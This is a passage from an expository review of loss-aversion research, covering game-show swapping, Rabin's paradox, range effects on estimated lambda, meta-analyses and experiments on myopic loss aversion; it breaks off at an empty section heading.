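Inertia is a tendency to stay with what you have because changing takes effort or might lead to regret. It can matter a great deal on the show because a contestant who follows expected utility is exactly indifferent to swapping, so a preference worth a few cents is enough to decide what she does with a box worth thousands of euros. If 16% of contestants always kept their box and the rest tossed a coin, 42% would accept the first offer to swap. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna compare the refusals to the "stickiness" that Daniel Friedman found in the Monty Hall problem, where people tend to keep their first door although switching would double their chances of winning.

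A bonus for swapping would help distinguish slight inertia from strong loss aversion. A few euros should overcome slight inertia, while a contestant with λ = 2 and two boxes left would want a third of h. The shows offered no such bonus, but Bar-Hillel and Neter offered one in university classes in Israel. They gave 61 students tickets for a bookshop voucher worth about $17, then offered each a chocolate truffle to exchange their ticket for an equivalent one. Only 25 students, or 41%, agreed. In two later experiments with small cash bonuses, 38% and 49% agreed. But when the objects were pens, more than 90% took the bonus and swapped.

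This is a clearer violation of expected utility than the television result, because a ticket plus a bonus is better than a ticket alone. The effort of exchanging can't be the main reason, since exchanging pens takes the same effort. Optimism about one's own ticket can't be the main reason either, because only 5 of the 36 students who refused to exchange in the first experiment thought theirs was more likely to win. Some were probably indifferent. The most common explanation, "All tickets are the same, so what difference does it make?", came from nine students who agreed to exchange and nine who refused.

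Bar-Hillel and Neter attribute the reluctance to exchange tickets to regret. They cite an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people read about two investors who had lost the same amount, one by switching to a bad stock and the other by not switching out of it. Almost everyone thought the one who switched would feel worse. But when Bar-Hillel and Neter varied whether students would find out that their old ticket had won, the exchange rate did not change in any consistent way. Even when they took exchanged tickets out of the draw, so that nobody could give away the winner, only 43% agreed to exchange. People may dislike the thought of acting and losing, even if they could never learn that they would have won by doing nothing.

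Maimaran found in *Reducing the Reluctance to Exchange Gambles* that people exchange tickets more readily when the two are guaranteed to end up worth the same. Both state-by-state loss aversion and regret predict this. But people were as reluctant to exchange when the tickets might differ in value as when they were certain to differ, which is harder to reconcile with a theory in which people weigh each possible loss by its probability.

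Blavatskyy and Pogrebna suggest that large stakes may help people overcome the endowment effect. The classroom rates cast doubt on this, because they are similar to the 42% on television. The comparison is rough, since fewer students might have exchanged without a bonus. Within the shows, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna found no link between the size of the remaining prizes and the decision to swap, but their estimates were very imprecise. They had 63 to 129 decisions per country, and their regressions included the average, the median and the spread of the prizes, which tend to rise and fall together.

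Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2008), in *Risk aversion when gains are likely and unlikely*, note that everyone on the Italian and British shows had applied to take part. People who want to gamble on television may be less loss averse than average, which would raise the acceptance rate. But the contestants vary more in age than the students in most experiments, with the Italians ranging from 23 to 70. British contestants could also take advice from the host and from others waiting to play, which may have influenced their choices.

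### Earlier luck and cash offers

The bank's cash offers provide a different test of reference dependence. Post and colleagues studied 151 contestants on the Dutch, German and American shows, where the offers didn't depend on what was in the contestant's own case. The average prize at the start was about €400,000 in the Netherlands, €100,000 in the United States and €25,000 in Germany. Under expected utility, contestants decide whether to accept an offer by comparing it with the prizes they could still win. It shouldn't matter whether good or bad luck left them with those prizes.

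Post and colleagues sorted contestants in each round by how lucky they had been. They called a contestant a loser if the average remaining prize would be in the lowest third even after the best possible next pick, and a winner if it would be in the highest third even after the worst possible next pick. The table shows how often each group accepted the cash offer from the second round on.

| Show | Losers | Neutral | Winners |
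|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| German | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| American | 8% | 18% | 14% |

Losers were the least willing to accept the bank's offers, although these were usually a higher percentage of the average remaining prize. Frank, a Dutch contestant, is an extreme example. Late in the game, he opened a case containing €500,000, and his average remaining prize fell from about €102,000 to €2,500. In the last round, he refused €6,000 in favour of an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10.

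In the three countries combined, the acceptance rates are about 8% for losers, 21% for neutral contestants and 16% for winners. The gap between losers and neutral contestants is far too large to be due to chance, but the one between winners and neutral contestants could be, at least in these simple counts.

Losers also have less money at stake, and expected utility allows people to be less cautious with smaller sums. To separate the effect of stakes from that of earlier luck, Post and colleagues had students replay 40 of the Dutch games for real money, one group for an average prize of about €40 and the other for about €400. Both groups stopped in round 6.9 on average, and the best offer they had refused averaged 82% of the mean remaining prize. Yet within the low-stakes group, losers accepted only 3% of offers, compared with 21% for neutral players and 19% for winners.

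Expected utility does not easily explain either result. When Post and colleagues fitted a utility function to the low-stakes group, it implied that an even chance of €1,000 was worth only €36. The function for the high-stakes group implied a value of €294 for the same gamble, although the students came from the same population. Their choices apparently depended on how the amounts compared with what they had started with.

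Post and colleagues explain this with a reference point that adjusts slowly. Suppose a contestant faces an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000 and has Tversky and Kahneman's median values for the curve and λ. If her reference point is €50,000, the gamble is worth €44,169 to her. If she has just lost the chance of much larger prizes and her reference point is still €75,000, neither outcome is above it, the value function makes her risk-seeking, and the gamble is worth €52,255. If she has been lucky and her reference point is still €25,000, neither outcome is a loss and the gamble is worth €47,745.

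Only part of this explanation needs loss aversion. Without it (λ = 1), the neutral contestant would value the gamble at exactly €50,000. The unlucky contestant would still take more risk than the neutral one, but the lucky contestant would take less. The extra risk-taking by winners, which is the weaker result, therefore supports loss aversion, while the stronger result for losers supports a reference point that depends on the past.

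The fitted λ was 2.4 for the Dutch show and 4.5 for the German and American ones, but these estimates depend on assumptions about an unobserved reference point. Post and colleagues accept that expected utility could fit better with an unusual utility function that changed with earlier outcomes. They also report that Steffen Andersen and colleagues found no loss aversion on the British show under several plausible reference points.

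Even a λ of 2.4 is compatible with the frequent swapping on the other shows. The reference point in Post and colleagues' model is an amount of money, and both boxes offer the same chances of falling short of it. A contestant could therefore strongly dislike winning less than she had hoped for and still not care which box she took home.

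## Accepting or rejecting bets that can win or lose

A game-show contestant never pays out of her own pocket, so researchers have to guess what she counts as a loss. The loss is clearer in a coin toss that pays €6 on heads and costs €4 on tails, since most people would see the €4 as a loss from what they have now. Many estimates of λ come from asking people to accept or reject bets like this. The estimates depend a good deal on which other bets people see in the same session.

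### Reading λ from a list of bets

Gächter (2021), with Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann, offered six coin tosses to 360 customers of a German car manufacturer. Heads always paid €6. Tails cost €2 in the first bet, €3 in the second, and so on up to €7. One of the six, drawn at random, counted for real money. If a person values small sums in proportion to their size and gives both sides of the coin the same weight, a bet to win G or lose L is worth ½G − ½λL. The person is indifferent when

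λ = G/L

Someone who accepts a loss of €4 but not €5 therefore has a λ between 1.2 and 1.5. Gächter and his co-authors used the midpoint, €4.50, which gives a λ of 1.33. The table covers the 326 people whose answers were consistent.

| Largest loss accepted | Share of people | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | above 3 |
| €2 | 9.5% | 2.40 |
| €3 | 16.0% | 1.71 |
| €4 | 25.8% | 1.33 |
| €5 | 17.8% | 1.09 |
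| €6 | 12.6% | 0.92 |
| €7 | 16.6% | 0.86 or less |

The median λ is 1.33, and by this measure 71% of the customers were loss averse. But that figure includes the 18% who accepted a loss of €5 and refused only the fair bet and the unfavourable one. A person with λ = 1 is indifferent to a fair bet and may well refuse it. Only 53% refused a bet with a positive expected value.

Curved utility and distorted probabilities change the formula to

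λ = (w⁺/w⁻) × G^α/L^β

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights that the person gives to an even chance of a gain and of a loss. With slight curvature (α = 0.95 and β = 0.92), the median person's λ rises from 1.33 to 1.37. If the gain gets only 0.86 times the weight of the loss, which is near the largest difference in the literature, λ falls to 1.15. Both changes together give 1.18. Using the largest loss accepted instead of the midpoint gives 1.50 without either change. The same answers therefore support anything from 1.15 to 1.50.

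If utility is nearly linear, expected utility predicts that people will accept every bet with a possible loss below €6. Some choices may depart from this through random error, but the errors should be symmetric. The bet with a €5 loss is worth 50 cents on average and the bet with a €7 loss is worth minus 50 cents, so the acceptance rate should be as far above 50% for the €5 loss as it is below 50% for the €7 loss. Only 17% of people accepted the bet with the €7 loss, so about 83% should have accepted the one with the €5 loss, but 47% did.

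The group was evenly split between accepting and rejecting the bet when the possible loss was about €4.90. That could mean a λ of about 1.2, or that people weighed gains and losses equally but had a general reluctance to bet, worth about 56 cents. They may also have favoured the middle of the list. If everyone had picked one of the seven stopping points at random, with equal probability, the median λ would also have been 1.33. The customers weren't answering at random, since hardly anyone refused every bet, but favouring the middle of this list makes people look loss averse.

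Varying the gain as well as the loss helps to separate these explanations. In 2007 Sabrina Tom and colleagues offered people many coin tosses, with gains up to $40 and losses up to $20, and fitted the equation

log odds of accepting = a + bG − cL

λ is c/b, where c is the effect of an extra dollar of loss and b is the effect of an extra dollar of gain. The constant a measures any general tendency to accept or reject bets. Response times can also help detect this tendency. Under expected utility with near-linear utility and symmetric errors, a is zero and b equals c, however noisy the choices are. Tom and colleagues found a median λ of 1.93.

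### Why refusing small bets is a problem for expected utility

Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that ordinary risk aversion can't explain such refusals. Suppose a woman would refuse, at every level of wealth, an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, and that extra money never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer. Let A be the utility of the last $10 she owns.

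1. Because she refuses the bet, another $11 would add at most A.
2. She would also refuse it if she were $11 richer. The $10 at risk would then come from the top of the $11 she had just gained, where each dollar is worth least, so it is worth at most 10/11 of that $11. The second $11 therefore adds at most 10/11 of A.
3. By the same reasoning, the third $11 adds at most (10/11)² of A, and so on. All the money in the world adds at most A(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11A.
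4. Losing $100 means losing ten lots of $10. The first lot is worth A. Refusing the bet when poorer means that each lower lot is worth at least as much as the $11 just above it, so the lots grow in value, and together they come to more than 14A.

She must therefore refuse to risk $100 on a coin toss, however large the prize. The conclusion is nearly as strange if she refuses small bets only over a limited range of wealth. In one of Rabin's examples, someone has $290,000 and would refuse to risk $100 on a coin toss to win $110 at any wealth up to $300,000. She must also refuse to risk $2,000 for an even chance of winning $12 million.

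One reply is to define utility over income, meaning the gain or loss from the bet, instead of total wealth. This blocks the second step, because a woman who has become $11 richer starts again from zero, and her refusal doesn't show how much she values the $11 she already has. Ariel Rubinstein suggested in 2006 that this version also counts as expected utility. But Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues point out in *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (2020) that utility of income is another name for dependence on a reference point. This version keeps the expected utility formula but drops the assumption that only final wealth matters, which is the part of expected utility that loss aversion contradicts.

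Another reply still defines utility over final wealth but distorts the probabilities. With linear utility, a person refuses the $11 bet if the chance of winning gets a weight below 10/21, or about 0.476. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 0.42 is below this threshold. Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to many theories of this kind, but their proof relies on an assumption about the other risks in a person's life that Bleichrodt and colleagues consider unrealistic.

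Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the weighting explanation directly. They measured the probability to which each person gave a weight of exactly one half, then used that probability in the bet. For example, they offered someone whose figure was 63% a bet with a 63% chance of winning €11 and a 37% chance of losing €10, which is worth €3.23 on average. If people had refused the original bet because of weighting, this change should have removed their reason to refuse. The researchers also separated a change in the reference point from a change in the outcomes. They found that neither distorted probabilities nor curved utility contributed to the refusals, and concluded that loss aversion was the only cause.

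Participants gave a plain yes or no to the bet, a wording the researchers chose because they expected it to produce the most loss aversion. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why people refuse such bets than about how often they do. Nobody has observed one person refusing the bet at every level of wealth. The argument for assuming that a person would is that people at very different levels of wealth refuse it, so a given person would probably still refuse after becoming €11 richer.

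### Changing the range of gains and losses

Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, suspected that Tom and colleagues found a λ of about 2 because their largest gain was twice their largest loss. They drew on decision by sampling, a theory in which people judge an amount by its rank among similar amounts that come to mind. If those amounts are $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, then $12 is larger than two of the five and has a value of 2/5. People compare gains with other gains and losses with other losses. When losses go up to $20 and gains up to $40, a $10 loss ranks about as high as a $20 gain, so losses should seem to count double. Swapping the ranges should make λ about one half, and equal ranges should make it 1.

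In the first experiment, 358 people recruited online each judged 64 hypothetical coin tosses. Gains ranged either from $6 to $20 or from $12 to $40, as did losses, which made four conditions. The second experiment repeated the first with 423 new people. In the last experiment, 88 people came to a laboratory at the University of Warwick, received £6 in cash, and judged 256 bets. The experimenter then drew one bet and, if the person had accepted it, tossed a coin to play it for a tenth of the stated amounts. The table gives the median λ, calculated from Tom and colleagues' equation.

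| | Gains to 40, losses to 20 | Both to 20 | Both to 40 | Gains to 20, losses to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by rank | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First experiment | 1.79 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Repeat | 1.59 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Laboratory, real money | 1.81 | not run | 1.23 | 0.93 |

Another experiment, with 429 people, used ranges of gains and losses up to $20 and $60. The median λ was 2.28 when gains had the wider range and 1.01 when losses did, so loss aversion disappeared but did not reverse. In the other experiments, the reversal was much weaker than the theory predicts, and it was clearly distinguishable from λ = 1 only in the repeat. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people also remember amounts from outside the experiment. Small payments out of a bank account are more common than small payments in, which would make a given loss rank higher than an equal gain.

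Near-linear expected utility with random error predicts a λ of 1 in every column, which is about right for the two middle columns. Prospect theory with a fixed λ of 2 matches the first column. Neither theory allows loss aversion among similar people to depend on which other bets they are offered.

People might instead have been trying to accept about half the bets, whichever bets they were offered. Walasek and Stewart simulated people who accepted a random half, or the half with the best average payoff, and found that this changed the constant in the equation but not λ. But someone who accepts bets whose ratio of gain to loss is above the middle ratio would get a λ of about 2 in the first column, with no change in the constant. The experiments can't easily separate this habit from ranking by memory. In either case, λ describes how the person responds to a set of bets rather than a fixed dislike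 of losing.

Rakow, Cheung and Restelli (2020), in *Losing my loss aversion*, repeated the experiment with stakes in either pence or pounds. They gave 154 adults 64 bets each, and 109 of them came back on another day for a different set. One range of stakes ran from 12 to 40 and the other from 24 to 80. In the first session, the median λ was 1.36 when gains had the wider range and 0.85 when losses did.

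Three bets, with equal gains and losses of 24, 32 and 40, appeared in every condition, so comparing acceptance across conditions doesn't require a formula for λ. The table shows how often people accepted these bets in the first session.

| | Gains to 80, losses to 40 | Gains to 40, losses to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Pence | 34% | 78% |
| Pounds | 26% | 54% |

Under near-linear expected utility, people are indifferent to a fair bet, so any acceptance rate is consistent with the theory. But the theory does not explain why the rate doubles when the surrounding bets get worse. A fair bet probably looks better among unfavourable bets than among favourable ones.

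The stakes had almost no effect on the median λ, which was 1.01 in pounds and 1.03 in pence. But people accepted 55% of the fair bets in pence and only 41% in pounds, so they were more cautious with larger sums even though the median λ barely changed. One reason is that a general reluctance to bet is included in the equation's constant, not in λ. Another is that λ can't be estimated for someone who rejects every bet, and most of the people who did so faced bets in pounds with the wider range of losses.

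Individual differences persisted to some extent. People's λ values (on a logarithmic scale) in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.30, but the rank correlation was only 0.16 and could have been due to chance.

### The dispute over small stakes

By 2018 some psychologists doubted that loss aversion was a general feature of choice. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that researchers had stretched the idea to cover behaviour with other causes, such as a preference for doing nothing. In a 2019 paper, Eldad Yechiam re-examined the early studies that Kahneman and Tversky had relied on and concluded that the two had over-interpreted them. Lejarraga, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, in *The attention–aversion gap*, describe a 2013 review by Yechiam and Guy Hochman of 24 studies with equal gains and losses. Only four found loss aversion on average, all of them among the 11 studies that stated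 the odds. In the other 13, people learned the payoffs from experience.

Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann replied in 2020 that loss aversion varies between people but exists even when only a few euros are at stake. They used the car customers' answers and added surveys of more than 17,000 Americans. The average λ was above 1 in all their studies of risky bets and above 2.25 in most.

Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, attributed the apparent loss aversion to the lists of bets. On one list, people could win $100 or lose $10, $25, $50 or $100. None of these bets was unfavourable, so people could show that they cared less about losses than gains only by accepting every bet. Mrkva and colleagues calculated each person's λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss refused. Refusing all four bets gives a λ of 10, and refusing three,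 two or one gives 4, 2 or 1.33 by Zeif and Yechiam's reckoning. If all the stopping points are equally likely and accepting every bet counts as zero, the average λ is 3.47, so careless answers on such a list look like extreme loss aversion.

Zeif and Yechiam ran six studies of about 400 people each on the survey platform Prolific. The first used the original lists. In the other five, the losses ranged equally far above and below the gain, for example from $4 to $8 for a gain of $6, and appeared in random order. The table shows how many people accepted the fair bet.

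| Gain and loss | Original list | Balanced lists |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 23% | 51%, 52% and, for real money, 69% |
| $10 | | 64% |
| $20 | | 50% |
| $40 | | 35% |
| $100 | 7% | 27% and 34% |

The order of the bets and the wording of the options accounted for part of the change. In the first study, half the participants saw the $6 bets in the original order, with the loss growing each time, and their average λ was 1.59. The other half saw the same bets in random order and averaged 1.32. With balanced losses, people who chose between "accept" and "reject" had an average λ of 1.00, while those who chose between the bet and "get 0" averaged 0.84.

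The overall average for the balanced $6 bets, 0.92, is about what a neutral person would produce, although it looks like a slight preference for gains. Someone who accepts or rejects the fair bet at random first refuses at either $6 or $7, and so scores either 1 or 0.86. The 69% acceptance rate for real money is a clearer sign of gain-seeking, but those participants had just received $8 to cover possible losses, and some may not have thought of it as their own.

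If people drift to the middle of whatever list they see, a balanced list, centred on the fair bet, will make them look neutral, just as a list centred on a favourable bet makes them look loss averse. The best comparison therefore uses the first bet each person sees, which no other bets can have influenced. In the random-order half of the first study, 53% of those who saw the fair $6 bet first accepted it, compared with 23% across the whole study. The 53% figure probably comes from only about 30 people. But in the later studies too, people were at least as willing to accept a fair $6 bet when it came first. This supports Zeif and Yechiam's view that the surrounding bets caused most of the refusals at small stakes.

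Their results at $100 fit expected utility less well. Only 45% accepted an even chance of winning $100 or losing $70, which is worth $15 on average. A person with logarithmic utility would accept this bet with total wealth of just $234, and if people prefer to accept, symmetric random error can't push acceptance below half. Acceptance was only slightly below half, the bets were hypothetical, and people may simply dislike risking a noticeable sum. But Rabin's argument applies to $100 as well as to $10, because both are small compared with most people's lifetime wealth.

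At least half of the participants refused to risk $50 to win $100 when they were given the original investment list, but at least half accepted the same bet when the list continued to losses of $150 and $175.

### Two averages of λ

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also give different values for λ. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles published or circulated between 1992 and 2017. The average was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart combined 19 data sets from 17 articles in 2018 and estimated λ at 1.31. Zeif and Yechiam report that only six of those 19 data sets showed significant loss aversion.

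The larger project used estimates of λ that researchers had reported. According to an earlier version (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), these came from surveys, stock prices and television game shows as well as laboratories, and used several definitions of λ. The smaller project included only experiments with mixed gambles whose original data were available, and excluded those in which each question depended on earlier answers. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart then fitted the same version of prospect theory to every data set, with the same exponent for gains and losses.

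If the exponents for gains and losses differ, λ depends on the unit of money. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of the other parts of prospect theory, and the averages correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. With these exponents in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the median car customer has a λ of 1.14 if we measure the bets in euros and 0.95 if we measure them in cents, so the same person appears loss averse in euros and gain-seeking in cents. Using a single exponent avoids this problem because the unit cancels out.

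Averages of ratios also tend to be too high, as they were with selling and buying prices. A λ of 2 and a λ of 0.5 are equal and opposite departures from 1, but their average is 1.25. The reported estimates were skewed toward high values in this way, with a median of 1.69 in the 2021 version.

These differences make 1.31 the better figure for how people treat mixed gambles in comparable experiments, though it rests on far fewer studies. But refitting the data can't remove a range effect, because the original bets stay the same. If most experimenters offered larger gains than losses, both averages are probably too high. Imai and colleagues found that estimates of other parts of prospect theory also depend on method. The way researchers elicited choices predicted the estimated curvature and probability weights better than any other feature of the studies.

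### Bets offered to the general public

Both averages also rely heavily on students. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 American adults an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses $1 on average, but 60% took it, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. A group of 87 experts, mostly economists, had predicted that about 30% of each group would accept.

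The researchers then estimated each person's λ from 20 choices, using a computer program that picked each bet based on earlier answers. The starting assumption was that people were loss averse, with an average λ of 2.3, but 57% of the adults had an estimated λ below 1, compared with 32% of the students. On a shorter version of the test, 47% of the same adults and 55% of a separate sample of 2,000 were below 1. When people in the second sample took the shorter test again about six months later, the correlation between their two results was 0.38. Loss aversion was more common among people who did well on tests of cognitive ability.

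Careless answers can't explain why 60% accepted the bet that could win $10 or lose $12, because they would bring the rate towards half, not above it. A general love of gambling doesn't fit either, because only 39% of the same adults preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, although the gamble was worth $7.50 on average. Near-linear expected utility with symmetric errors predicts the opposite of both results, with a majority choosing the $15 gamble and a minority accepting the bet that could lose $12. A utility curve that made people cautious enough to take the $5.90 would make them even less willing to risk $12 to win $10.

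As in most such experiments, participants received money beforehand to cover their losses, so they may have felt they were gambling with someone else's money. Chapman and colleagues tested a model in which people took into account that they couldn't lose more than they had received, and it fitted the choices very poorly. Earlier surveys of the general public had found more loss aversion. But one of the best known, from 2011, reported a median λ of 2.38 from 56 lotteries, none of which had a negative average payoff. With a reference point of zero, researchers could not have used those lotteries to identify anyone who cared much less about losses than gains.

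## Betting repeatedly with frequent or infrequent results

Some people who refuse a single bet would take a long series of the same bet. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson wrote that he had offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and that the colleague refused but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that this pair of choices contradicts expected utility if the colleague would also refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. Taking the series still sounds reasonable, because a hundred bets win $5,000 on average and the chance of losing money overall is only about 1 in 2,300.

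### Samuelson's theorem

The condition is that the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and Tomás (2015), in *Some (Mis)facts about Myopic Loss Aversion*, give the range as $10,000 below his starting wealth to $20,000 above it. If he would, he should refuse any series of up to a hundred bets. The proof works backwards:

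1. Suppose he has played 99 bets. Whatever he has won or lost, he would refuse another bet at his new level of wealth, so 99 bets are better than 100.
2. By the same reasoning, 98 bets are better than 99, 97 are better than 98, and so on.
3. No bets at all are therefore better than 100.

For someone who maximises expected utility, the proof works even if he must commit to all 100 bets at the start, although Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues argue that it works only if he is free to stop early. If the last bet lowers his expected utility after every possible run of 99 results, it also lowers his average expected utility across those runs.

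The condition itself is much harder to accept. A person with logarithmic utility takes the single bet whenever total wealth exceeds $200. Someone who refuses it throughout Samuelson's range must value each additional $200 at most half as much as the previous $200, so gaining $20,000 would matter less to him than losing $200. By reasoning like Rabin's, he would also refuse an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $200.

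Loss aversion explains the colleague's answers more easily. Suppose λ is 2.5 and value is otherwise linear. One bet is worth

½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25

so he refuses it. Two bets, judged by their combined result, are worth

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25

so he accepts them. A win and a loss together make a gain of $100, and the loss inside it no longer hurts. If he judged each toss separately, the two bets would be worth −50. Any λ between 2 and 3 leads him to refuse one bet and accept two.

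Expected utility can reproduce these numbers if the colleague's utility function has a kink at his present wealth, with each dollar above it worth 0.4 of a dollar below it. Samuelson's condition then fails, because after winning $200 he would stay above the kink even if he lost the next bet, so he would accept it. But it would be a strange coincidence for everyone's utility of wealth to have a kink at exactly what they own today. Prospect theory doesn't need this coincidence, because its kink moves with the reference point.

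Whether people refuse a single bet also depends on how it is worded. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, cite a 1992 study in which 45% of people said they would play an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. When Ert and Erev asked people to choose between the same gamble and a certain $0, 78% took the gamble. Perhaps some of Samuelson's listeners would have accepted one bet if he had offered it as a choice against a certain $0.

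### Myopic loss aversion

Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler applied the same idea to the stock market in 1995. Over the long run, American shares had earned far more than bonds. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott had estimated that ordinary risk aversion could explain the difference only if investors' relative risk aversion was above 30, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility. Benartzi and Thaler proposed that investors are loss averse and look at their results often, a combination they called myopic loss aversion. Share prices frequently fall over short periods, so someone who checks often feels many losses, even if the long-term result is good. In Benartzi and Thaler's simulations, the returns on shares were consistent with investors weighing losses about twice as heavily as gains and evaluating their portfolios once a year.

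In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*, Thaler, Tversky and colleagues (1997) tested this with students who divided money between two funds. One fund behaved like shares and the other like five-year bonds, which the students had to learn from the results. Those who saw results most often earned the least. They ended with about 41% of their money in the share fund, compared with about 70% for those who saw yearly results. In another condition, the researchers raised all the returns until neither fund could lose money, and students also took more risk, as loss aversion predicts.

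Because the students had to discover the returns, they may have differed in what they learned as well as in how they felt about losses. The share fund beats the bond fund more often over a year than over a month, so a student who picked the fund that usually did better would choose shares more often after seeing yearly results, even without being loss averse. Later versions of the task with payoffs expressed in small numbers also did not reproduce the effect of removing losses.

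### Nine rounds with known odds

Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, told students the odds so that they did not need to learn them. In each of nine rounds, students received a fresh sum of money and decided how much of it to bet. They had a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times their stake and otherwise lost it. In one group, 41 students chose a bet and saw the result every round. In the other, 42 students chose one bet for three rounds at a time and saw the three results together. The first group bet 50.5% of its money on average, and the second bet 67.4%.

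With linear value, a loss-averse person who judges one round at a time finds a bet of $1 worth

⅓ × 2.5 − ⅔ × λ

which is negative if λ is above 1.25. If the person bets $1 in each of three rounds and judges only the total, these are the possible results:

| Wins | Chance | Total result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 27 | +$7.50 |
| 2 | 6 in 27 | +$4.00 |
| 1 | 12 in 27 | +$0.50 |
| 0 | 8 in 27 | −$3.00 |

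A single win is now enough to avoid a loss. The gains add 37.5/27 to the value and the loss subtracts 24λ/27, so the person refuses only if λ is above 37.5/24, or about 1.56.

Frequent results should therefore change bets only for people whose λ is between 1.25 and 1.56. Someone with λ = 2 should bet nothing in either condition. Brown and colleagues' average λ of 1.955 therefore fits the usual explanation of the experiment poorly, and the average of 1.31 from the smaller meta-analysis fits it much better.

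We can make a rough prediction from the German car customers, whose λ Gächter and his co-authors measured with coin tosses. About 47% of them had an estimated λ below 1.25, and another 26% had one of about 1.33. If everyone bet all or nothing according to these thresholds, the average bet would be 47% with frequent results and 73% with infrequent ones. Gneezy and Potters found 50.5% and 67.4%, which is close given that their subjects were Dutch students rather than German car customers.

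Individual bets fit much less well. If value is linear, people should bet everything or nothing. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2010), in *Reevaluating evidence on myopic loss aversion*, re-examined several of these experiments and found that most people bet an amount in between. These people's average bet did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so most of the overall difference must come from how many people bet everything or nothing.

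Allowing for curved value and distorted probabilities doesn't make the usual λ fit the betting results either. In *Myopic Loss Aversion Revisited*, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna calculated that people's distortion of probabilities largely cancels the effect of loss aversion, and cancels it exactly for conventional versions of prospect theory. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a stake of 100 has a value of about −30 in one round and about −29 over a block of three, so a person with these preferences would refuse both.

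The students may also have cared more about how likely they were to lose than about how much. They lose money in two-thirds of single rounds but in only 30% of blocks. Zeisberger, Langer and Weber point out in *Why does myopia decrease the willingness to invest?* that the lotteries in the earlier experiments could not separate aversion to the chance of a loss from aversion to its size. Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting bets in this task, but someone who only counts losing periods has no λ in the usual sense.

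### Professional traders

In 2005 Michael Haigh and John List tested whether inexperience explains the effect by giving the Gneezy and Potters task to 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. Both groups bet more when results came less often, and the difference was larger among the traders. This was surprising because more experienced traders had shown a weaker endowment effect in List's studies at sports-card shows.

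The sums in Haigh and List's experiment were small compared with what traders handle at work. Francis Larson, List and Robert Metcalfe therefore ran an experiment, published in 2016, in traders' ordinary working environment, with more realistic returns and with profits that carried over from one period to the next. Traders who saw prices infrequently invested 33% more in risky assets than traders who saw prices frequently, and earned 53% higher profits.

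The effect also persisted in an experimental market where people traded the risky asset with each other. In *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters (2003) found that the asset's price was significantly higher when traders received results less often and had fewer chances to change their holdings.

### A large failure and a larger replication

In 2017 John Beshears and colleagues reported the most expensive test, paying participants more than $200,000. They used real investment funds and weekly periods over a year, and found no sign that people took more risk when they saw results less often. They concluded from further tests that the effect depended on the extreme bet in the original experiment, in which people either more than tripled their stake or lost all of it.

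In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) objected that this study had changed several things at once and that many earlier studies were too small to detect a modest effect. They recruited 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria and changed the original task step by step. Each of the 12 groups had 182 to 193 people. The last column shows, in standard deviations, how much more people invested when they decided and saw results every three rounds instead of every round.

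| Possible returns | Rounds | Money carried over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +250% or −100% | 9 | No | 0.45 |
| +230% or −90% | 9 | No | 0.36 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | No | 0.27 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | No | 0.29 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | Yes | 0.28 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | Yes | 0.42 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The fifth row has the same returns and carry-over as the version in which Beshears and colleagues found no effect, so the effect can't require the extreme bet. The condition with both a longer series and carried-over money had the second-largest difference, about 12 percentage points. Schwaiger and colleagues had expected both features to weaken the effect, because both should make people think further ahead.

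The effect is harder to find among online workers. Schwaiger and Hueber (2021), in *Do MTurkers exhibit myopic loss aversion?*, studied 937 people on Amazon's crowdworking platform and found no significant effect in the full samples. It appeared only among the more attentive workers with the original bet, and it didn't appear when the chance of winning was raised to one half. Mild loss aversion predicts this second result, because at even odds the two thresholds rise to λ = 2.5 and λ = 7, and only about a tenth of the car customers could have had a λ in that range.

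### What expected utility predicts

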